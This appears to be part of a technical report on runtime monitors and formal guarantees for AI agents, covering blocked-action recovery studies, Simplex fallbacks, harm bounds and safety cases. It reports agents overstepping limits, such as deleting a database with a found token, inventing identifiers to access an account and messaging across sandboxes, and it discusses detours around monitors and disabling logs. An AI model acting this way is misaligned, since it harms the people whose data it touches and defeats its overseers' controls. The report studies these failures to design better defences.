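When a monitor blocks a command, the agent's task is still unfinished. Suppose the monitor stops the database agent from deleting 3,000 duplicate customer records. The agent may then propose something safer, or it may find another way to do the same damage. If the agent was halfway through a job, stopping may itself cause harm.

A monitor can respond in five main ways, each of which is safe only under certain conditions:

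| Response | What happens next | What makes it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The agent proposes another action | The monitor checks the new proposal against all the original requirements |
| Substitute | Software runs a similar, permitted action | The substitute still does what the user wanted |
| Hand over | A simpler, trusted program takes control | That program works from the current state |
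| Ask a person | The agent waits for an answer | The person can judge the action, and waiting does no harm |
| Halt | The run ends | The unfinished state is harmless |

### Letting the agent revise its plan

A refusal works best when it includes instructions for meeting the rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote a database query with a security hole and tried to publish the code. The paper's monitor, FORGE, blocked this because the agent had not run a security scan since the edit, and it returned an instruction to run one. The scan found the hole, the agent rewrote the query and scanned it again, and FORGE let it publish. The agent had not noticed the hole, so a refusal without this instruction might not have helped.

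Revising a plan can also remove one of its protections. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to scan a file before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent might use another scanner or switch to a tool that uploads the file without scanning it. A rule attached to the original upload tool would miss that unscanned upload, but a rule that no unscanned file may leave the system would catch it.

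If the agent asks a person for approval after a block, the approval must cover only what that person saw. In the monitor described in *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a confirmation works once, for one action with fixed arguments. It becomes invalid if the relevant records change before the action runs.

### The verifier tax

One much-cited experiment suggests that agents rarely recover from a block. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, ran 2,970 episodes on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, using two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared three designs:

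- **No verifier:** the model's tool calls ran immediately.
- **General verifier:** the model first planned each step, and a verifier then checked the proposed call against general standards of correctness.
- **Verifier with rules:** the same design, but the verifier's instructions also included the company's rules.

After a rejection, the agent received the reason and could try again. If the verifier rejected three proposals in one turn, the system accepted the last one automatically.

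A script then searched the records for violations: changing data before identifying the customer, acting without the customer's confirmation, and using invented identifiers. A completed run with any violation did not count towards the safe success rate. Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks completed, followed by the safe success rate.

| Model and tasks | No verifier | General verifier | Verifier with rules |
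|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% / 0% | 25.3% / 0.7% | 23.3% / 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% / 0% | 20.0% / 0% | 21.5% / 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% / 0.7% | 26.0% / 5.3% | 25.3% / 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% / 2.6% | 5.5% / 4.4% | 5.5% / 2.9% |

The verifier intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking calls, but the safe success rate stayed below 5% in all but one condition. Sah and colleagues report that recovery after a block ranged from near zero to 21%. The designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), which is the "tax" in the paper's title.

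### Was blocking to blame?

The data don't support Dantas and colleagues' conclusion that blocked agents looked for other unsafe routes. The safe success rate was 0% to 2.6% even without a verifier, so blocking can't explain the low rate. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, adding a verifier raised the rate from 0.7% to about 5%.

The models also failed most tasks whether or not the verifier rejected an action. Across the designs with a verifier, runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither. GPT-OSS-20B's near-zero recovery rate in retail is based on three cases.

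Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and gained access to an account. The verifier might not have stopped this, because its instructions were to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity. This may explain why most completed tasks still contained a violation even though the verifier intercepted so many.

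The same model also served as both agent and verifier, so it could miss its own mistakes when verifying. The automatic acceptance after three rejections is a poor safety rule; Claude Code's auto mode instead returns control to the user. The rule had little effect on these results, though, because it applied in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier. When Sah and colleagues counted those 28 runs as failures, the number of successes fell by only one.

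One example also casts doubt on the audit. Sah and colleagues describe an airline run in which GPT-OSS-20B recovered safely after the verifier with rules blocked a refund that the airline's rules forbade. The agent explained the rule and transferred the customer to a person. Yet the table shows no safe successes for that model and design on airline tasks. Either the audit counted this run as a violation, or the run wasn't part of the main experiment.

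The experiment is good evidence that a small model checking its own calls did little to make these agents follow the rules. It doesn't show that blocking prevents an agent from completing a task safely. The token figures overstate how many tokens verification uses, because the designs with a verifier also added a planning step.

### Do stronger models recover?

Dantas and colleagues found no study that had reproduced these figures. Palumbo and colleagues ran a related test with stronger models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used τ²-bench, a later version of the benchmark, and checked each call with formal rules instead of a language model.

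| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without FORGE | 74.7% | 86.3% |
| Tasks completed with FORGE | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| Tasks completed in runs with at least one block | 52 of 68 (76.5%) | 108 of 131 (82.4%) |

The average cost of running the models rose by less than 4%. Blocking probably helped because a forbidden change often leaves the database in the wrong final state, which the benchmark counts as a failure. But Gemini's success rate on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

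These results are strong evidence against the idea that agents generally can't recover from a block. They don't show whether the improvement over Sah and colleagues' results came from the models, the formal rules or the feedback, because all three differed. Palumbo and colleagues wrote their rules for the benchmark they tested on, so recovery may be harder where the rules fit the task less well.

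Sankar and colleagues tested the effect of feedback separately, using five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Some agents were told only that a call had not run, while others were also told which rule it had broken and given a hint.

| | Bare refusal | Refusal with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Refused actions that the agent later carried out properly | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |
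| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without LeanGuard, the agents completed 72.7% of the tasks. Feedback made them less likely to repeat a blocked call, but its effect on completed tasks was small enough that it could be due to chance. Some of the refused actions, such as forbidden refunds, had no permitted version, so the agents were right to give up on them. This makes the low recovery rates less alarming.

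Where an error message appears can affect what the agent does next. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) kept the content of error messages the same but changed how the agent received them. One way of delivering them gave some Llama models a severe tendency to stop working. Keeping the failed call in the conversation and adding the error as a new user message avoided this.

### Repairing the blocked call

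Software can sometimes correct a call itself. Agent-C, for example, deletes the faulty part and has the model continue. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that searches for a small change to a refused call and proves that the rules permit the result. If an agent has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and tries to spend another 70, the program can reduce the 70 to 40, provided the user would accept less.

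A program ran on 1,613 recorded refusals, 252 of which were due to the values in the call. It found a permitted change for 88 of those 252, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 cases, it sent a refund to the original payment method.

A proof that the rules permit a refund to the customer's credit card doesn't show that the customer wants the refund to go there. Designers must separately specify which changes preserve the user's intention. The agents in this test never received the repairs, so we don't know whether the repairs would have helped.

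### The Simplex architecture

An agent that keeps proposing harmful actions may have to give up control. The *Simplex architecture* provides another algorithm to take over. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another, and traces the idea to the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" by Lui Sha, who supervised Crenshaw's dissertation.

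*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture as a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers first used it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update running controllers. *GURU* (2026) notes that the architecture has since spread to flight control and spacecraft.

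The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still prevent harm. Suppose an untrusted program drives a car towards a wall, and the safe controller does nothing except brake. Let D be the distance to the wall, v the speed, b the braking deceleration and a the greatest acceleration the untrusted program can command. If the monitor checks every Δ seconds, it can leave the untrusted program in control only when

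D ≥ vΔ + ½aΔ² + (v + aΔ)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the furthest the car could travel before the next check. The last is the distance it would then need to stop.

At 20 metres per second, with b = 5, a = 2 and Δ = 0.5, the car could travel 10.25 metres before the next check and reach 21 metres per second. It would then need 44.1 metres to stop, for a total of about 54.4 metres. If the wall is 60 metres away, the untrusted program can keep control for another half second. If the wall is 50 metres away, the monitor has to brake immediately, even though the car could stop in 40 metres. If the monitor waited, the car might be 39.75 metres from the wall at the next check and need 44.1 metres to stop.

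More generally, let S be a set of states in which the fallback can keep the system safe without ever leaving the set. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule:

- If the proposed action would lead to a state in S, allow it.
- Otherwise, use the fallback's action.

As with a shield, a system that starts in S stays there, no matter what the untrusted controller does. Designers can build the monitor without understanding how that controller works, which makes the approach attractive when the controller is a language model.

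Engineers have to work out a shield's safe set in advance. A Simplex monitor can avoid this by simulating the fallback from the predicted next state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a version that checks whether the simulated path stays within the permitted states and ends in a small region where the fallback can remain safely.

Either way, the guarantee depends on an accurate model. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, but the monitor's model still uses 5. The monitor lets the untrusted program continue when the car is 60 metres from the wall. If the program accelerates, the car is 49.75 metres from the wall at the next check and needs 55.1 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even though the monitor then brakes.

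### Stopping halfway through a migration

Braking is an obvious fallback for a car, but a software agent may have no equivalent. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt ideas such as Simplex to agents built on language models. *GURU* proposes using existing validated programs, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm, as fallbacks. This helps only when such a program exists for the agent's task.

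Suppose an agent is migrating a company's customer table to a new format. The company's website can't run on a half-converted table, so it is offline and must be back within 60 minutes. The agent converts the table in ten batches and saves each one to the database before starting the next. Each batch takes at most five minutes to convert, and a tested script can undo a batch in four minutes.

If the monitor halts the agent after five batches, the records are split evenly between the two formats and the website can't restart. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that ends the whole session when it blocks a forbidden upload. Ending the session is sensible for preventing a leak, but here it would prolong the outage.

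The undo script could serve as the fallback. After k batches, the agent has used up to 5k minutes and the script needs another 4k to undo them, so the monitor must ensure that 9k ≤ 60. Six batches satisfy this, but seven would take 63 minutes. The monitor would therefore stop every migration before the seventh batch, even when nothing has gone wrong.

To continue past that point, the company needs a second fallback, such as a tested script that can finish the remaining batches. The table would then be ready after about 50 minutes, if the agent had converted the earlier batches correctly. But a company with a script that can do the conversion could run it from the start. The agent would be useful only for work the script can't do, such as deciding how to convert unusual records.

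Existing tests of stopping mostly examine what the agent reports. *When Tools Fail* (2026) tells agents to stop if they can't complete a required step and to state which step failed. *AgentAbstain* (2026) accepts a report that a necessary tool has failed, but not a workaround that the agent presents as a complete result. An agent could pass either test by reporting honestly and still leave the website offline.

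Engineers can reduce the danger by designing the job around *safe stopping points*, states in which the agent could stop for good without causing harm. In this example, the agent could fill a new table while the website continues to use the old one. The monitor could then halt the agent after any batch without taking the website offline. Once someone has checked the new table, ordinary software can switch the website over. If the software keeps both tables up to date after the switch, it can also switch back without losing new orders.

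## What would a formal guarantee for a long-running agent need?

In the migration example, halting the agent is harmless only if the website ignores the new table. A proof that the monitor can always halt the agent doesn't show that it does. A guarantee for the whole job would have to link each of the agent's actions to its effects on the company and list every assumption.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

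*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around a guarantee of this kind. It combines a world model, which must include what the designers are unsure about, with a specification of acceptable effects and a *verifier*. The verifier uses the world model to check the system or its outputs against the specification, and produces a proof or a risk bound that others can check.

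They argue that testing alone is not enough for systems that could do serious harm. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They compare AI to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

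Suppose the database agent wants to delete 3,000 duplicate customers. It has already moved their orders to the records it intends to keep. Under this proposal, the deletion would go through these steps:

1. The agent submits the command to the verifier instead of running it.
2. The world model gives the possible effects. The database removes 3,000 rows, and a background program then asks the payment company to cancel those customers' subscriptions.
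3. The specification requires that every order still exists and every paid subscription continues.
4. The verifier looks for a possible outcome that breaks the specification. It finds a duplicate record with a paid subscription, so it rejects the command and returns this example.
5. The agent moves the subscriptions as well and submits the command again. The verifier now finds a proof.
6. The command runs. A monitor compares the result with the model's prediction, and a backup system takes over if they differ.

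As with Tether, an untrusted AI can write the proof, because a trusted program of a few hundred lines can check it.

If the engineers had left the background program out of the world model, as they left it out of the test copy, the verifier would have approved the first command with a correct proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this kind of error. Suppose the agent provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The agent then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

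(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Because risk accumulates with every step, a 99% guarantee over 10,000 steps requires the risk at each step, ε, to be at most about 1 in a million. That limit must hold at every step regardless of what happened earlier, and nobody has a good way to measure ε for a company's computers.

Authorising the agent for a limited time can make verification easier. When the time runs out, the agent must pass verification again or move to a safe state. Each proof is then shorter, but the risk of a wrong model still adds up across periods.

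### Bounding harm when the true model is unknown

The formula treats the model's error rate as given. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead keep many candidate models, which they call theories. Each theory starts with a prior probability and becomes more or less probable depending on how well it predicts the data. Each theory also gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm.

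Suppose there are three theories about a deletion, and all three started with equal probability:

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Only the customer rows disappear | 90% | 0.1% |
| Some orders disappear too | 8% | 50% |
| Some subscriptions end too | 2% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 5.9%. But if the third theory is true, the chance is 90%, so the average greatly understates the risk in the case that matters most.

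Bengio and colleagues use the worst prediction among the plausible theories. They rank the theories by current probability and keep each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory kept,

at every step and for every action, provided that α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory.

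With δ = 5% and a prior of one third, α must be below 0.0167. At α = 0.016, the third theory stays on the list because 2% is more than 1.6%. The bound is therefore 90%, and a cautious system would block the deletion. Raising α to 0.05 would remove the third theory and lower the bound to 50%, but the guarantee would then hold with less than 85% probability.

The proof resembles the argument for a monitor's sequential test. Bad luck can make the true theory look unlikely for a while, but the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it always stays above α. Because the combined probability of any group of theories is at most 1, the true theory then always stays on the list, and the highest prediction on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

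Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that doesn't need this list. The bound is the largest product of a theory's probability and its chance of harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. In the example, that gives 0.04/0.0167, or about 240%, which is too high to limit a probability.

A third result applies when observations are independent and come from one fixed source. After enough data, the theory with the largest such product predicts at least as much harm as the true theory. But the result doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations aren't independent, because its actions affect what it sees next.

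### What the bound requires

The list of theories has to include the true one, and the designers need a lower limit on its prior to choose α. If nobody has thought of the background program, the list may contain only theories in which subscriptions are safe, and the bound will be too low.

The bound can also be far too high. A theory may fit all the data and still predict harm from a harmless action. If the system always blocks that action, it may never collect the evidence that would rule out the theory.

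Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a simulated game with ten actions. An action's reward depended on a hidden list of which of its ten features counted, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. There were only 1,024 possible lists, so the program could calculate the probability of each. With a small α, the system blocked nearly every action, so it caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked few actions and often caused explosions. At values in between, it did about as well as a system that used the average prediction, so the extra caution brought no clear benefit in this game.

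Even knowing the true theory doesn't make a long run safe. A system that knew it, and allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of explosion, still exploded often. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within the game's 25 steps would be 93%. To limit the risk of a whole run, a designer would have to divide a budget among the steps:

P(any harm in the run) ≤ δ + the sum of the limits at each step.

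If the second term can total at most 1% over 10,000 actions, the average limit per action is again 1 in a million. The system would therefore have to block almost any action that is even slightly risky under one plausible theory.

For realistic problems, it is intractable to compute the probabilities exactly or to search for the most cautious plausible theory before every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to approximate both. But the proof doesn't cover a network's errors, and the agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. A complete theory of a company's systems may also be too large to use, so Bengio and colleagues want bounds that work with partial explanations.

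Recording harm raises another problem, because one theory might predict when customers lose subscriptions and another when the company's log records a loss. No data can distinguish the two while the log is accurate, but an agent that follows the second could avoid "harm" by disabling the log. The bound helps because, with a small enough α, the list will probably keep both theories until the log first fails. If tampering with the log also counts as harm under the first theory, the system can block the first attempt to disable it.

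### Promises that depend on other components

A single world model of the agent, its monitor, its backups and the company's database would be very large. *Assume-guarantee reasoning* splits the proof by component. Each component has a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions about the components around it. Engineers can then verify each component separately and check that every assumption matches another component's guarantee.

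| Component | Promises | Assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | No deletion runs without a backup less than an hour old | The backup service reports times correctly |
| Backup service | It reports times correctly and can restore any backup for 48 hours | Nobody deletes its storage |
| Permission system | The agent cannot delete the backup storage | The agent gets no administrator rights |
| Login service | The agent gets no administrator rights | The agent cannot read an administrator's password |

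No component guarantees the last assumption, so the proof is incomplete until someone shows that the agent cannot reach any such password. At PocketOS, the agent found a powerful token in an unrelated file. This kind of check would have required someone to identify which component prevented that.

This table includes no guarantee about the language model's own behavior. The proof allows the model to attempt any action, so the proof still holds if the model is confused or malicious.

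Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose a monitor works only if its log is intact, and the log stays intact only if the monitor blocks tampering. Arguing that each works if the other works doesn't prove that either does, because that statement is also true when both have failed. The argument becomes valid as an induction over time steps. If the log has been intact up to step t, the monitor blocks tampering at step t + 1, so the log is still intact after that step. If the log is intact at the start, neither ever fails. This induction works for safety properties, because any violation has a first moment, but not for guarantees that something will eventually happen, because two programs could each wait forever for the other to act first.

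The promises may also be probabilistic. By the union bound, the chance that at least one promise fails is at most the sum of each component's chance of being the first to break a promise. Each of these chances has to cover every way the component could fail while the others are still working, including an attack aimed at it.

Many AI components have no specification, so it is unclear what they could guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues point to methods that start from a requirement for the whole system and automatically derive what each part must guarantee.

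### Combining exploration, monitoring and recovery

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions. Because it learned carefully, only 1 in 1,000 is harmful. The monitor misses 10% of the harmful actions, and the company cannot recover from 20% of those it misses. The expected number of unrecovered harms is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.2.

If an agent attempts ten harmful actions, each with a 10% chance of getting past the monitor and then a 20% chance that nobody can undo it, the chance of at least one unrecovered harm is about 18%, assuming the actions are independent. Even if they aren't, the union bound limits the chance to 20%.

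This multiplication is correct only if 20% is the rate at which recovery fails for the harms the monitor misses. Engineers are more likely to test the two protections separately. They might find that the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and that recovery fails for 20% of harmful actions, without checking how much the two groups overlap.

One false belief could often defeat several protections at once. At PocketOS, a monitor that shared the agent's false belief about the volume would have allowed the deletion, and the backups gave no protection because they were on the same volume.

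The two test results are compatible with very different totals:

| How the failures are related | Expected unrecovered harms |
|---|---|
| The company can recover from every harm that the monitor misses | 0 |
| Monitor and recovery failures are unrelated | 0.2 |
| One harmful action in 20 defeats both, and the other failures are unrelated | 0.58 |
| Every harm that the monitor misses is unrecoverable | 1 |

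Without evidence about how the failures are related, the engineers can claim only the last figure, which is five times the original estimate. The recovery system then adds nothing to the guarantee, even though it works 80% of the time.

Dalrymple and colleagues include the same condition when they explain fault trees, a standard method in safety engineering. If two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, both fail together at most once in n² uses, but only if their failures are independent. Two monitors built on the same language model probably wouldn't fail independently.

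A valid bound would use conditional rates:

P(any unrecovered harm) ≤ n × h × m × r.

Here h is an upper bound on the chance that the next action is harmful, m on the chance that the monitor misses a harmful action, and r on the chance that recovery fails after a miss. Each bound must hold at every step, whatever happened earlier in the run, so an average over ordinary tasks isn't enough.

To measure r, engineers must test recovery on harmful actions that the monitor missed. If the monitor misses 10%, they need about 1,000 harmful test actions to get 100 misses. If recovery fails in 20 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for r is about 13% to 29%. If the limits on h, m and r each have 95% confidence, the engineers can be only 85% confident that all three are right.

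### Long plans and changing plans

Dantas and colleagues list ten open problems in their review and rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the most important. Others concern plans that change during a run, several agents working at once, and replanning with a proof.

A verifier can't check a long plan by trying every sequence of actions, because an agent that chooses among 20 tool calls at each step has about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten calls. The usual solution is an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every permitted action preserves. Shields work this way, and the work of verification doesn't grow with the length of the run. In the offline version of the migration, the invariant is that the time used so far plus the time needed to undo the work is at most 60 minutes. The hard part is finding an invariant that is strong enough to prevent harm but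 still lets the agent finish its task.

The agent may also have no complete plan to verify in advance, because it usually chooses each tool call after reading the result of the last one. If each result could lead to three different next steps, a ten-step task already has 59,049 possible paths.

When the agent changes its plan, the verifier has to check the new plan against the original specification, taking into account what the agent has already done. Suppose the agent may export at most 100 customer records, and it has exported 80 when its plan fails. The new plan may export only 20 more, but a verifier that ignored the earlier exports would allow another 100.

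The system must also stay safe while the verifier works. Five batches into the offline migration, the agent has used as much as 25 minutes, and undoing the work would take another 20. That leaves 15 minutes to find and verify a new plan before the undo script has to start.

Two agents can cause harm together even if each one's plan is safe on its own. Suppose a company has an old backup and a new one. One agent checks that the new backup exists and then deletes the old one, while another checks that the old backup exists and then deletes the new one. If both check before either deletes, the company loses both backups. Two agents with ten actions each can interleave them in 184,756 ways, so testing may easily miss a harmful order. Assume-guarantee reasoning can help if each agent's software is guaranteed to hold a lock while it checks and deletes. The second agent would then see that only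 one backup was left.

### Safety cases

Proofs can cover only some of these claims, so a company needs a way to combine proofs with tests and expert judgement. One way to do this is a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The method comes from safety-critical industries, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) re-examines its foundations for the most advanced AI systems.

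For the database agent, the top claim might be "the chance of losing customer data during this task is below 1%". Each supporting claim would have its own kind of evidence. A proof could show that the agent's account cannot delete backups, tests could estimate how often the monitor misses a harmful command, and a recovery drill could show how long a restore takes. The case would also need an argument that these claims together support the top claim. That argument should cover shared causes of failure, and persuasive writing can hide a gap in it.

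In September 2026, the month after it paused its largest planned run, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs.

It is harder to argue that a training run is safe than that a finished product is, because the model keeps changing and a test of Monday's version is weak evidence about Friday's. The case would have to rely heavily on the sandbox, the permissions and the monitors, which stay the same while the model changes. It would also need tests of these controls against a model more capable than the current one. The July incident, in which agents in separate sandboxes exchanged messages, shows how a case could fail. A case that assumed those agents were isolated would have rested on a false claim, however good its other evidence.

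### What has the Safeguarded AI programme produced?

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI agents. It aimed to give AI the kind of quantitative guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

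ARIA has since changed that plan. In November 2025, it cancelled the £18 million competition for a team to develop the machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he expected commercial models to gain most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also dropped the next round of funding for applications such as energy networks and moved its focus to cybersecurity.

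Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected and to international agreement on using gatekeepers becoming less likely. The £18 million went to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. One planned tool is a database that stores only theorems with verified proofs. Others would help people review specifications, because a mistake in a specification would undermine every proof based on it.

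By late 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a further round opened on 4 September, with applications due by 31 October and decisions by 30 November. Teams build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team attacks it. The programme ends in December 2027.

In an earlier project, a team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. This is useful groundwork, but it doesn't guarantee how an agent will behave. The programme now mostly uses AI agents to produce verified software, which is a different goal from guaranteeing what an agent will do. ARIA attributes the change to speed and politics, so the change doesn't show that the original goal was impossible.

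### Are such guarantees attainable?

Critics argue that nobody can model an open world. A company's systems depend on outside services, staff who change their minds, and forgotten programs. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty. For example, it can list everything a person might do without predicting which they will choose, and the verifier can then check every possibility. This protects against anything on the list, but the verifier can approve fewer of the agent's actions as the list grows.

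They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. The argument may hold for such an AI, but it doesn't help with accidents like the one at PocketOS, where an agent deleted a database without understanding what it was doing.

Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world. A company that trusts its test results, for example, assumes that future tasks will resemble the tests. A world model makes such assumptions explicit, so a regulator or an outside engineer can challenge them. This is a good reason to write world models, but it doesn't make the resulting bounds tight enough to use.

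Harm is also hard to specify, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues accept, the term is vague and a measurable substitute may stop tracking it once a capable system starts to optimise against that substitute. If the specification only counts lost orders, an agent could satisfy it by keeping every order but corrupting the addresses. They propose specifying the result for the whole system where possible. For example, engineers can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can write a formula for recognising one in a camera image. They also suggest using AI to find cases where two proposed specifications disagree.

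Some harms depend entirely on meaning, such as malicious code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues conclude that no formal guardrail can stop such attacks without also blocking useful work. Checking the code against a specification of what the program should do might catch the malicious code, but someone would have to write a specification for every program.

The most basic objection is that a proof about a model may not hold in the real world. Even Tether's proofs depend on the operating system, the software that records system calls and the network proxy all working correctly. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Koohestani adds that a proof made before deployment may stop being valid once an agent starts interacting with the real world.

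Dalrymple and colleagues agree that the model may be wrong, so they want a monitor to watch for signs of this and a backup system to take over. That works if the signs appear before the harm, but in the subscription example, the first sign might be the cancellations themselves.

Verified software has a good record within its limits. Ammann cites a research programme in which attackers failed to break verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. AI is also making proofs easier to produce. In a four-week project, Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify parts of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which relays a report in Ars Technica. When the researchers ran their system on older versions with known flaws, it found the flaws. But these were all fixed software with precise requirements.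 An agent that cleans up a customer database has no fixed plan of action and no complete list of what its employer would regard as harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect narrower guarantees to be useful even if the ambitious ones fail. They suggest machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and hardware with a remote off switch. A proof that an agent's account cannot delete backups would also be a narrow guarantee. It requires an accurate model of the permission system, and that model is far smaller than a model of the company.
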